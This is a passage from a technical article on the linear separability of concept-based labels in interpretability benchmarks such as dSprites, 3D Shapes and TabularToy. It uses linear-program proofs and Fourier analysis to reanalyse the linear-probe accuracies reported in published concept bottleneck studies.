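Adding them gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 4. Many solvers return suitable multiples when they find no solution, and anyone can verify this by addition. Freixas and colleagues point out that the linear program always provides a short proof, whereas it isn't known whether a short equal-sums proof always exists. For a yes-or-no label on k concepts, the linear program's proof needs at most k + 2 combinations.

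With three or more classes, the proof may have to involve several classes at once. Suppose the inputs have one column for each dSprites shape and another that is 1 for large sprites, and the label follows this table.

| | Square | Ellipse | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | B | C |
| Large | B | C | A |

A linear classifier can separate any two of these classes but not all three, so a search for conflicts between pairs of classes finds nothing. Let v_A, v_B and v_C be the weights that the three scores put on the "large" column. For squares, the highest score must change from A to B when the size goes from small to large, so v_B > v_A. Similarly, ellipses require v_C > v_B, and hearts require v_A > v_C. These three conditions can't all hold, and the six corresponding inequalities in the linear program add up to 0 ≥ 6. For labels with several classes, running the whole linear program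 is therefore safer than testing the classes two at a time.

### Why the original labels pass

The classes in the original dSprites formula are linearly separable despite products such as c₁c₂, because each class corresponds to one conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. For example, class 2 requires c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0, while c₄ and c₅ can take any value.

A linear classifier can score each class as minus the number of its conditions that are violated. The condition cᵢ = 1 contributes −(1 − cᵢ), and the condition cᵢ = 0 contributes −cᵢ. Both terms are affine, so the score is too. The table gives the scores for all eight classes under the formula in Parisini and colleagues. The last column uses the ellipse from the earlier worked example, whose concepts are (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

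| Class | Conditions | Score | Score for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0, c₃ = 0 | c₁ − c₂ − c₃ − 1 | −1 |
| 1 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0, c₃ = 1 | c₁ − c₂ + c₃ − 2 | −2 |
| 2 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1, c₃ = 0 | c₁ + c₂ − c₃ − 2 | 0 |
| 3 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1, c₃ = 1 | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 3 | −1 |
| 4 | c₁ = 0, c₄ = 0, c₅ = 0 | −c₁ − c₄ − c₅ | −2 |
| 5 | c₁ = 0, c₄ = 0, c₅ = 1 | −c₁ − c₄ + c₅ − 1 | −3 |
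| 6 | c₁ = 0, c₄ = 1, c₅ = 0 | −c₁ + c₄ − c₅ − 1 | −1 |
| 7 | c₁ = 0, c₄ = 1, c₅ = 1 | −c₁ + c₄ + c₅ − 2 | −2 |

The correct class always scores 0, because the combination violates none of its conditions. Every combination satisfies all the conditions of exactly one class, so it violates at least one condition of every other class, and those classes score −1 or lower. The correct class therefore scores at least 1 higher than every other class on all 32 combinations, so we can tell without a solver that these scores satisfy all 224 inequalities of the linear program.

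The same proof works for 3D Shapes, where each class has three or four conditions, and for the version of the dSprites label in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which only swaps two concepts. A linear classifier trained on the true concepts should therefore reach near-perfect accuracy on these labels. If its accuracy is noticeably below 100%, the fault is in the fitting or the data.

More generally, the proof covers any decision tree whose leaves all have different labels. Each step in a decision tree is a yes-or-no question about one concept, and the answers on the way to a leaf form a conjunction. The dSprites label is such a tree, with eight leaves and eight labels.

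The proof no longer applies when leaves share a label, as in exclusive-or, which is a tree with four leaves and only two labels. A less obvious example in dSprites is the label for whether the class number is odd, which equals c₃ for squares and ellipses and c₅ for hearts. Writing combinations as (c₁, c₃, c₅), the label is 1 for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1), so the odd-or-even label isn't separable, although it contains less information than the eight-class label. On the full grid, a linear classifier can get at most 11/12 of the pictures right, or about 92%. The eight-class classifier avoids this limit because it first picks the highest of eight scores, a non-linear step that a single affine function can't perform.

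A label can be linearly separable even when several leaves of its tree share a value. For example, the tree for "c₁ and c₂" has three leaves and two labels, and it is separable. Whether a counting task is separable depends on the exact question. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, list exclusive-or and counting among the tasks on which a concept bottleneck model with a linear head can fail. With yes-or-no concepts, "exactly two of the five concepts are true" is not separable, because holding one concept at 1 and two at 0 leaves an exclusive-or of the other two. "At least two are true" is separable with equal weights. The count itself, treated as six classes from 0 to 5, is also separable. If n is the number of true concepts, give class m the score 2mn − m², which is affine in the concepts. The correct class, m = n, then scores highest, and every other class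 scores lower by (m − n)², which is at least 1.

### How rare separable labels are

With k binary concepts there are 2^k combinations and 2^(2^k) possible yes-or-no labels. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* lists how many of these labels are linearly separable for up to nine concepts. The table also gives the number of affine labels, which is 2k + 2.

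| Concepts | Possible labels | Affine | Separable | Separable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 12 | 94,572 | about 1 in 45,000 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 14 | 15,028,134 | about 1 in 1.2 trillion |

The counts include the two constant labels and labels that ignore some of the concepts. For two concepts, *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) gives two constant labels and twelve other separable labels. Only exclusive-or and its negation are not separable.

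*Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) explains why the share falls so fast. A linear classifier with d parameters has a capacity of about 2d points. If the points are in general position, meaning that no unusual number of them lie on a common line or plane, exactly half of all labellings of 2d points are separable. With more points, the share drops quickly. A linear classifier on k concepts has k weights and a constant, so its capacity is 2(k + 1), while the number of combinations is 2^k. For three concepts both numbers are 8, but for five the capacity is 12 and there are 32 combinations.

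For N points in general position, Cover's formula for the number of separable labellings is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. With two concepts, N = 4 and d = 3, and the formula gives the exact answer, 14. With three concepts it gives 128, but the true number is 104. The formula overestimates because the corners of a cube are not in general position. Each face, for example, has four corners on one plane.

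*Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (Anthony, 2026) represents each linear classifier as a point in a space with k + 1 dimensions, one for each weight and one for the constant. Each concept combination cuts this space in two, with the classifiers that give it a positive total on one side and those that give it a negative total on the other. Together, the 2^k cuts divide the space into regions. Two classifiers give the same answers on every combination exactly when they are in the same region, so the number of regions is the number of separable labels.

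This picture also shows how easily a label can stop being separable. Crossing one wall of a region changes the answer for a single combination and gives another separable label, but changing the answer for a combination that doesn't supply a wall gives a label that no linear classifier fits. With "c₁ and c₂", changing the answer for (0, 0) gives the negation of exclusive-or, while changing any of the other three leaves a separable label. Anthony proves that the average number of walls per region, taken over all separable labels on k inputs, is at most 2k. For five concepts, an average of at most 10 of the 32 combinations supply walls, so changing one answer at random in a typical separable label is more likely than not to make it inseparable.

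A separable yes-or-no label's values on the combinations that supply its walls also distinguish it from every other separable label. So if a researcher knows that a label is separable and the data include all of its wall combinations, any linear classifier that gets those right also gets every missing combination right. This isn't guaranteed if the researcher doesn't know that the label is separable.

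Cover's count is over all possible labels, whereas the best-known theorem in *Perceptrons* is about one label, parity. Parity is 1 when an odd number of concepts are true, so exclusive-or is the parity of two concepts. The theorem is that no linear classifier can fit the parity of k concepts, even if its inputs also include every product of up to k − 1 of those concepts.

The shares in the table give every possible label equal weight, so they are not the chance that a benchmark label is separable. According to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, from a website on pattern recognition, labels are never equally likely in practice. Most of the 4.3 billion labels on five concepts have no short description, but people write labels with short formulas, which are often separable. Of the labels discussed above, "and", majority, "at least two" and the original benchmark labels are all separable, while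 "exactly two" and "is the class number odd" are just as short but not separable.

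## Constructing labels that a linear probe cannot fit

Many short formulas give linearly separable labels, so a researcher who wants a label that a linear probe cannot fit has to build one deliberately and then check it. Parisini and colleagues built three new labels by adding product terms to the original formulas for dSprites, 3D Shapes and TabularToy. No linear classifier fits the new dSprites or 3D Shapes label, but one does fit the new TabularToy label as printed, so adding a product term does not guarantee that a linear probe will fail.

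### Writing a label as a sum of products

A formula in concepts coded 0 and 1 can be misleading about which concepts act alone and which act together. The majority label on three concepts, for example, equals

c₁c₂ + c₁c₃ + c₂c₃ − 2c₁c₂c₃,

which has no single-concept terms at all, although each concept by itself predicts the label 75% of the time. The trouble is that a product such as c₁c₂ is correlated with c₁ and c₂, so it contains part of their separate effects.

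A different coding removes this overlap. Let xᵢ = 2cᵢ − 1, which is +1 when the concept holds and −1 when it doesn't, and code a yes-or-no label f the same way. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) proves that f can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different concepts. This sum is called the Fourier or Walsh expansion. With k concepts there are 2^k products, including the empty product, which is the constant 1. The order of a term is the number of concepts in its product.

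The coefficient of a product is the average of f times that product over all concept combinations. For "c₁ and c₂", f is +1 on one combination and −1 on the other three, so the constant term is (1 − 3)/4 = −½. For x₁x₂, f times the product is +1 on three combinations and −1 on the one where both concepts are false, so the coefficient is (3 − 1)/4 = ½.

| Label | Expansion | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
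|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ and c₂ | −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Majority of three | ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃ | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Exclusive-or | −x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of three | x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns show how much of the label's variance comes from terms of each order. If the concepts are independent and each holds half the time, different products are uncorrelated, so each term contributes the square of its coefficient. The best least-squares line keeps the constant and the first-order terms and misses everything else. The order-1 column is therefore the R² of a linear fit, and it matches the values found earlier for these labels. (The lecture notes by O'Donnell and Tan give majority a weight of ½ at both order 1 and order 3, but squaring their own coefficients gives ¾ and ¼.)

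A label can have high-order terms and still be linearly separable, as majority is despite its third-order term. "All five concepts hold" is a more extreme case. Its 31 non-constant terms have equal coefficients and only five of them are first-order, so a linear fit explains just 5/31 of the variance, or 16%, yet a linear classifier gets every combination right. The expansion measures how much a linear fit misses, but determining whether a label is separable requires the linear program or an equivalent proof.

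### Parity

The parity of m concepts is, up to sign, a single term of order m. If the concepts are independent and balanced, their parity is uncorrelated with every function of fewer than m of them, including non-linear functions.

If a function g ignores one of the m concepts, say xⱼ, it has the same value on any two combinations that differ only in xⱼ. The parity has opposite signs on these two combinations, and they are equally common, so their contributions to the correlation cancel. All the combinations can be paired this way, so g and the parity are uncorrelated.

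Even a lookup table therefore does no better than guessing on a parity task if one of the m concepts is left out. With all m concepts, a lookup table is perfect, but the best possible linear accuracy is 75% for two or three concepts, 69% for four or five, and 66% for six. On three concepts, for example, a linear classifier can get six of the eight combinations right by predicting 1 when at most one concept is true. Logistic regression doesn't reach even these accuracies, because its best fit sets every weight to zero, as it does for exclusive-or.

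*Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) notes that the products are uncorrelated when the variables are independent and both values are equally likely. The full dSprites grid fails the second condition, because the shape concept c₁ holds for two thirds of the pictures. The exclusive-or of shape and scale then equals "not small" for every square and ellipse, so scale alone predicts the label 67% of the time. The best linear classifier reaches 83%, because it only has to misclassify the combination of shape and scale with the fewest pictures. A researcher can avoid this by using only the other four concepts, which are all balanced, or by sampling equal numbers of pictures with c₁ = 0 and c₁ = 1. The effect is small on 3D Shapes, because only the viewing angle is unbalanced, and only slightly.

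Parity is an extreme test because no single concept helps predict the label on its own. Most labels that people care about depend partly on single concepts and partly on combinations of them, and building such a label takes more steps.

### A recipe

1. Start from a label that is known to be separable, such as the original dSprites label.
2. Change it, either by adding product terms to the formula or by merging classes from different branches of its decision tree.
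3. List every concept combination with its new label.
4. Run the linear program on the list. If there is no solution, keep the proof, which may be as short as four combinations with equal sums.
5. Count the pictures in each class, and compare the counts with those of the original label.

When a label is a class number rather than a quantity, the effect of adding a product to it depends on how the classes are numbered. Subtracting c₃c₄, for example, moves every combination with c₃ = c₄ = 1 into the class with the next lower number, which would be a different class under a different numbering. The list in step 3 is therefore more reliable than the formula.

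Merging classes can be easier to control. For example, we can take the original dSprites label as Parisini and colleagues print it and merge each square-and-ellipse class with a heart class: 0 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and 3 with 7. The new label is 2c₂ + c₃ for squares and ellipses and 2c₄ + c₅ for hearts.

If we write each combination as five digits, c₁ to c₅, then 11100 and 00011 now have label 3, while 10011 and 01100 have label 0. Both pairs have the same sum, 11111, so no linear classifier can fit the merged label. The merged label's four classes each contain exactly a quarter of the full grid, although the original classes had unequal shares.

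### The three modified labels

To produce what they call a sizeable misspecification, Parisini and colleagues subtract four products from the dSprites class number for squares and ellipses or for hearts:

y_new = y_original − (1 − c₁)c₃c₄ − c₁(c₂c₅ + c₃c₅ + c₂c₄).

The formula changes the class of 12 of the 32 combinations. For squares and ellipses, the class used to depend only on scale and orientation, but now it also depends on the positions. For hearts, it now depends on orientation as well as position.

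The new label isn't linearly separable. Combinations 10110 and 11001 have label 1, while 10000 and 11111 have label 0. For example, the label of 11111 is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because all three products in the second bracket equal 1. Both pairs add up to (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), so no linear function can score both label-1 combinations above both label-0 combinations.

For 3D Shapes, the new label is

y_new = y_original − 3c₁c₂c₃ − c₄c₅c₆ − c₁c₃c₅ + c₂c₄c₆.

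This label isn't separable either. Combinations 000101 and 111000 have label 0, while 101000 and 010101 have label 2, and both pairs add up to 111101. The formula changes the labels of 18 of the 64 combinations. Four classes originally had eight combinations each and the other eight had four each, but class sizes now range from 11 in class 0 to one in class 11. One combination, 110101, also crosses between branches. It has c₅ = 0 but moves from class 3 to class 4, which previously contained only combinations with c₅ = 1.

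The new TabularToy label is 1 when

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2.

A linear probe can fit this rule despite the product term. The expression c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂ is 1 if c₁ or c₂ holds and 0 otherwise, so the rule is "c₃ and (c₁ or c₂)". It holds exactly when c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is greater than 2.5.

| c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ | Label | c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ | Above 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
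| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | yes |

The printed rule differs from the original majority label only for 110, and the labels are still linearly separable. The rule therefore can't explain the low accuracy that Parisini and colleagues report for a linear head on this task. The experiment may have used a different rule, or training may not have found the best linear fit.

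The formula would have worked if it had subtracted 2c₁c₂c₃ instead of c₁c₂, because the label would then be "exactly two of the three concepts hold", which isn't linearly separable. The size of the coefficient matters too. Subtracting c₁c₂c₃ only once would have had no effect on the label, because when all three concepts hold, the result is 3 − 1 = 2, which still meets the threshold of 2.

### What else changed in the dSprites label

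The modified dSprites label changes the class sizes as well as separability. The original label assigns four combinations to every class, while the modified label assigns 8, 5, 2, 1, 4, 6, 4 and 2 combinations to classes 0 to 7. Each class's share of pictures also depends on shape, because combinations with c₁ = 1 have twice as many pictures as the others.

| Class | Combinations, original | Combinations, new | Pictures, original | Pictures, new |
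|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 8.3% | 4.2% |

Always predicting class 0 gives 17% accuracy on the full grid under the original label and 33% under the new one. The new label is easier to guess, so the difference in guessing accuracy can't explain why a linear head does worse on it. If anything, the fall in accuracy understates the effect of the wrong model class.

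The modification matters more when researchers compare other properties of models trained on the two labels. Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the mutual information in learned concepts with that in the true concepts. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The modification changes this number a lot.

| Information about the label, in bits | Original | New |
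|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Scale alone | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Orientation alone | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Horizontal position alone | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Vertical position alone | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All five concepts together | 2.92 | 2.65 |

These values are for the full grid. The five single-concept values add up to the total under the original label, but to only 1.84 bits under the new one. The remaining 0.81 bits can be obtained only by looking at several concepts together. Scale and orientation have also lost most of their individual value. If a model stores more extra information in its orientation concept after the change, the cause could be the linear head or the small amount of information the true concept now provides by itself.

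### Controls that isolate the form of the label

The cleanest comparison uses two labels with the same class shares, one linearly separable and one not. It is better to choose labels whose shares already match than to reweight the pictures. For example, class 3 of the modified dSprites label contains only the combination 11100, so giving all eight classes equal weight would raise that combination's share of the data from 1/24 to 1/8 and make the concepts correlated.

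In one family of labels, the label equals the scale concept c₂ but is reversed whenever certain other concepts all hold. Since c₂ is balanced and independent of the other concepts, half of the pictures have label 1 however often the reversal happens. The researcher can therefore vary how much of the label is non-linear without changing the class balance.

| Label | Pictures with a reversed answer | Best linear accuracy | Separable partner |
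|---|---|---|---|
| c₂, reversed if c₃, c₄ and c₅ hold | 12.5% | 93.75% | 2c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ ≥ 3 |
| c₂, reversed if c₄ and c₅ hold | 25% | 87.5% | c₂ + c₄ + c₅ ≥ 2 |
| c₂, reversed if c₄ holds | 50% | 75% | c₄ |

The last label is the exclusive-or of c₂ and c₄. In each row, the best linear classifier misclassifies half of the reversed pictures. Two reversed pictures that differ only in c₂ require an output of 1 when c₂ is false and 0 when it is true. A classifier with a positive weight on c₂ can't produce both outputs, so it gets at most one of the two pictures right. A negative weight causes the same problem on the unreversed pictures, which are at least as common. For the middle row, the rule "c₂, or both c₄ and c₅" is linearly separable and reaches the limit of 87.5%.

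Each partner is a separable label that also splits the pictures in half and disagrees with c₂ as often as the label it is paired with. In the middle row, the reversed label's partner is the majority of c₂, c₄ and c₅. Both labels agree with c₂ on 75% of pictures, so c₂ gives 0.19 bits of information about each. If accuracy falls on the reversed label but not on the majority label, neither class balance nor the strength of c₂ can explain the drop. Both labels can also be used with an image encoder because they don't depend on orientation (c₃), which can't be fully determined from pictures of squares and ellipses. The labels in the top row need c₃, so they are better suited to probes on the true concepts.

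The match isn't complete, because c₄ and c₅ are each informative about the majority label but not about the reversed one. A complete match is impossible for yes-or-no labels on balanced, independent concepts. A label's constant and first-order coefficients are its Chow parameters, as defined in *Sketching Approximability of (Weak) Monarchy Predicates* (2022). By Chow's theorem, no other label has the same Chow parameters as a separable label.

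To prove this, let f be separable, let T be a linear total that is positive where f is 1 and negative where f is 0, and let g be another label with the same Chow parameters. The average of (f − g) × T is then zero, because T contains only a constant and first-order terms. But (f − g) × T is positive wherever f and g differ and zero elsewhere, so f and g must be equal everywhere.

If the two labels had equal class shares and each concept gave as much information about one as about the other, they would have the same Chow parameters, up to signs that one can fix by renaming a concept as its opposite. Renaming doesn't affect separability, so a separable label and an inseparable one can't match on all of these quantities. A researcher can match the class shares exactly, which also matches the concepts' total information about each label if the concepts determine it. They can then match the information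 from the most informative concept and report the differences for the rest.

The graded design helps with the part that can't be matched. If misspecification causes an effect such as leakage, the effect should be small when 12.5% of answers are reversed and larger at 25% and 50%. At each level, it should also exceed the effect on the separable partner. Parisini and colleagues have one modified label per dataset, so they can't check for this trend.

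### Exclusive-or and counting in scenes with several shapes

Turan and colleagues designed two tasks so that no linear probe on the concepts could fit the labels exactly. Each scene has between one and four shapes, which are squares or circles and orange or blue. The model receives perfect concepts, which give, for each position in the scene, whether there is an object and its shape and colour. In the exclusive-or task, a scene belongs to class one if it contains an orange square or a blue circle but not both. In the counting task, it belongs to class one if exactly one shape is blue. Scenes with two shapes are enough to show that neither task is linearly separable, because with a suitable choice of shapes each task becomes a simple exclusive-or.

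Turan and colleagues generated 5,000 scenes and compared a linear layer with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 16 units. They trained both on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest.

| Task | Linear layer | Small network | Most common class, if scenes are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 76.6% | 95.3% | 56% |
| Counting | 67.7% | 98.2% | 59% |

The calculation in the last column assumes that all numbers of shapes from one to four are equally likely, as are all kinds of shape. Under these assumptions, the linear layer is 21 points above the baseline on exclusive-or but only about 8 points above it on counting. Its 67.7% on counting is also below what the best linear classifier would achieve. A rule that predicts class one whenever at most one shape is blue needs only a linear count of the blue shapes, and it would be right about 77% of the time. The layer's accuracy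 on counting therefore seems to reflect how it was fitted as well as its linear form.

The small network shows that the concepts contain enough information, which rules out an incomplete concept set as the main cause. But the exclusive-or task requires the model to combine colour with shape for each object, check whether any object qualifies, and then compare the two answers. The score doesn't show which of these steps is hardest for the linear layer, whereas the reversal labels above involve only one non-linear step.

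Turan and colleagues also give two everyday examples of relationships they consider non-linear. The first is an illness that requires three of five symptoms. If that means at least three, the label is linearly separable with equal weights, as majority is. The second is a crop yield that depends on the product of rain and fertility, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum.

Their more useful point is that misspecification depends on the list of concepts as well as the label. A linear classifier could solve the counting task if "exactly one blue object" were itself a concept. They argue against relying on such concepts because these are harder to detect and interpret, and each new task would need its own. For example, "exactly one blue object" is almost useless for the exclusive-or task.

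### Tasks where the concepts don't determine the label

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced three small datasets to test bottleneck models that represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. All three can be hard for an ordinary bottleneck with a linear head, but for different reasons.

In the exclusive-or dataset, the input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. Each concept indicates whether one of the numbers is above 0.5, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two concepts. This is a clean test of misspecification because the concepts determine the label, but a linear head on the true concepts cannot fit it. The 75% limit applies because all four combinations of concepts are equally common. If a bottleneck with a linear head exceeds this limit, its learned concept values must contain something that the true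 ones don't.

The trigonometric dataset starts from three hidden numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As in TabularToy, the model receives seven values computed from them, and the three concepts are yes-or-no functions of the hidden numbers. But the label is based on a linear function of the hidden numbers, not of the concepts. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), which reuses the dataset, explains that the dataset is meant to show the advantage of graded concept values over yes-or-no ones.

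Suppose the concepts record which of three numbers are positive, and the label records whether their sum is positive. Two small positive numbers and a large negative one then have the same concepts as two large positive numbers and a small negative one, but different labels. The best prediction from the concepts is the majority sign, which is right about 84% of the time. Majority is linearly separable, so a lookup table can't do better than a linear head. The remaining 16% error comes entirely from the incomplete concept set.

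The dot-product dataset has two hidden two-dimensional vectors, with one concept for each. A concept is true when its vector points in broadly the same direction as a reference vector, meaning that their dot product is positive. The label is true when the two hidden vectors have a positive dot product with each other. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* describes this dataset as a way to show the advantage of representing each concept with a vector.

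How well the concepts predict the label depends on the reference vectors. If every example has new, randomly chosen reference vectors, the concepts carry no information about the label, and no model that uses only the concepts can beat 50% accuracy. If the reference vectors are fixed and point in the same direction, two hidden vectors on the same side are within 90 degrees of each other 75% of the time. The best guess is then "yes" when the concepts agree and "no" when they differ. A lookup table reaches 75% with this rule. The rule is the negation of exclusive-or, so a linear classifier can follow it on only three of the four concept combinations and reaches 62.5%. In this case, the incomplete concept set lowers accuracy by 25 points, and the misspecified linear head lowers it by another 12.5.

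## Reading the accuracy of a linear probe on ground-truth concepts

If a linear probe on the true concepts reaches only 80% accuracy, the concepts may not determine the label, they may determine it in a way that no linear classifier can fit, or training may have missed a linear classifier that fits. A researcher can tell these cases apart by fitting two more models to the same concepts and running the linear program described earlier.

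### Three models on the same concepts

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit a lookup-table model, which predicts the most common label for each concept combination. If its accuracy is below 100%, some pictures have the same concepts but different labels, so the concept set is incomplete.
2. Fit a small neural network. It should match the lookup table. If it scores lower, it is too small or badly trained.
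3. Fit the linear model. If it scores lower than the lookup table, suspect misspecification.
4. Run the linear program on the list of combinations and labels to confirm the suspicion.

The lookup table needs enough pictures of each combination. The full dSprites grid has enough, with at least 15,360 pictures of every combination. With a hundred binary concepts, though, most entries in the table would be empty, so the neural network has to replace it. The network doesn't need to be large. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained small networks for a related task, predicting one dSprites concept from a model's learned version of another, and their results barely changed once the hidden layer had about 32 units.

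The fourth step matters because accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a label is linearly separable. A probe can score 97% even when no linear classifier can separate the label perfectly, and poor training can leave a probe at 70% on a label that is linearly separable.

Several faults can also occur together. The total error then splits into three parts:

- The gap between 100% and the lookup table comes from the incomplete concept set.
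- The gap between the lookup table and the best possible linear classifier comes from the linear form.
- The gap between the best linear classifier and the fitted one comes from the fitting.

The reference accuracy, which is the accuracy of a head trained separately on the true concepts, includes all three.

### The reported accuracies

Parisini and colleagues report reference accuracies for three situations. In the first, the head receives every concept and predicts the original label. In the second, they remove some concepts. In the third, a linear head receives every concept but predicts the modified label, with its extra product terms.

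| Task | All concepts, original label | Some concepts removed | Linear head, modified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.687 |
| dSprites | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| 3D Shapes | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.859 |

The exact test predicts the first column, since all three original labels are linearly separable. The second column should match the accuracy of a lookup table on the remaining concepts, which is easy to calculate for two of the tasks.

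On dSprites, the missing concepts are the two positions, which determine the class only for hearts. The reported accuracy of 0.749 matches the 75% limit calculated earlier from the printed formula.

On TabularToy, the label is the majority of three concepts, each of which records whether a normally distributed number is positive. If one concept is missing, the other two settle the label whenever they agree. Two such numbers with correlation δ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(δ)/π, which is 58.0% at δ = 0.25. When the two concepts disagree, the missing one decides the label and is equally likely to be true or false, so the best guess is right half the time. The limit is

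0.580 + 0.420 × 1/2 = 79.0%,

close to the reported 0.786. It is the same when two concepts are missing, because a second concept either agrees with the first or leaves a tie. At δ = 0.75, the other setting in the paper, the limit would be 88.5%, so the reported value almost certainly belongs to δ = 0.25.

The 3D Shapes value is harder to reproduce. Without object hue and scale, for example, the limit on the full grid is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 62.5%. If the data contain only every other hue, as in the reduced versions that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made, one value of the object-hue concept covers 60% of the pictures, which raises the limit to 65%. This is close to 0.655, but removing other pairs of concepts gives similar numbers.

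A linear head could reach the calculated limits on both dSprites and TabularToy. On dSprites, it can classify the squares and ellipses correctly and assign every heart to the same class. On TabularToy, it can output the value of one of the remaining concepts. If the lookup table scores below 100% and a well-fitted linear model scores just as low, the concept set is purely incomplete.

### How much of the shortfall is due to the linear form

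The modified labels give the opposite pattern, because all the concepts are present and a lookup table classifies perfectly. The linear form doesn't account for the whole shortfall in the last column, because the best linear classifiers for the printed labels do better than the reported heads, by a large margin on dSprites.

For the modified dSprites label, a linear classifier can use the shape concept to separate squares and ellipses (classes 0 to 3) from hearts (classes 4 to 7). It then needs one weighted sum for each group.

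| Group | Weighted total | Cut-offs between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and ellipses | 4c₂ + 2c₃ − c₄ − 3c₅ | 0.5, 3.5, 5.5 |
| Hearts | 2c₄ + c₅ − ½c₃ | 0.25, 1.75, 2.75 |

Giving each class its own linear score can produce these cut-offs, as it did for counting true concepts. The classifier is right on 31 of the 32 combinations. Its only error is 11111, where the total of 4 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 2 puts the combination in class 1, but its label is 0.

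The best possible accuracy for a linear classifier on the full grid is 23/24, or 95.8%. The earlier proof that the label is not linearly separable used two pairs of combinations with equal sums (10000 + 11111 = 10110 + 11001). Any linear classifier gets at least one of these four combinations wrong, and each makes up 1/24 of the grid.

For the modified 3D Shapes label, the linear program has a solution once seven of the 64 combinations are left out: 010101, 011101, 111101, 101010, 101011, 101110 and 101111. A linear classifier can therefore get at least 89.4% of the full grid right.

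| Modified label | Lookup table | Best linear classifier | Reported linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
| dSprites | 100% | 95.8% | 80.7% |
| 3D Shapes | 100% | at least 89.4% | 85.9% |

Under the printed labels, the probe's linear form explains only about 4 of the 19 points of accuracy lost on dSprites. The other 15 must come from the fitting, a different mix of pictures, or a label that differs from the printed one. A different mix seems unlikely to explain much. If the data contained every other scale, for example, the best linear accuracy would rise to about 97%, because the classifier could get a combination wrong that had become rarer.

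This makes the reference accuracy a weaker measure of misspecification. It measures how well a particular trained head performs on perfect concepts. A head that scores 0.807 on dSprites isn't necessarily "19% misspecified", because another linear head could remove most of that error. Turan and colleagues' linear layer for counting blue shapes also did worse than a simple linear rule.

### The TabularToy discrepancy

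TabularToy has the largest gap. The modified label is linearly separable as printed, so the form of the head can't explain the reported 0.687.

Chance in the test set can't explain the 31-point gap either. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 1,000 test examples for this task. If the later experiment used the same number, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.69 would be about 1.5 points.

The accuracy is a weak clue. At δ = 0.25, the all-true and all-false combinations each make up 18.5% of the data, and the other six make up 10.5% each. A head that is right on the first two and on three of the other six scores 68.5%. This would happen if the label were "exactly two of the three concepts are true" and the head always predicted 0. That label isn't linearly separable, so it would have suited the experiment.

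But a linear classifier could reach 81% on that label by predicting 1 whenever at least two concepts are true. An unpenalised logistic regression fitted to convergence would score only about 50%, because it would predict 1 only when all three concepts are true. So this explanation holds only if the label was different and the head learned almost nothing, and the match with 0.687 may be a coincidence.

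The cause is still unknown, but the code released with the journal version by Parisini and colleagues should make it possible to find. One could print the label for all eight combinations, run the linear program on them, and then fit the head without a penalty until the loss stops falling. If the printed labels match the formula, the fault is in the training. The same check on the 32 dSprites combinations would show what caused the 15-point shortfall in accuracy there.

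### Best linear accuracy and fitted accuracy

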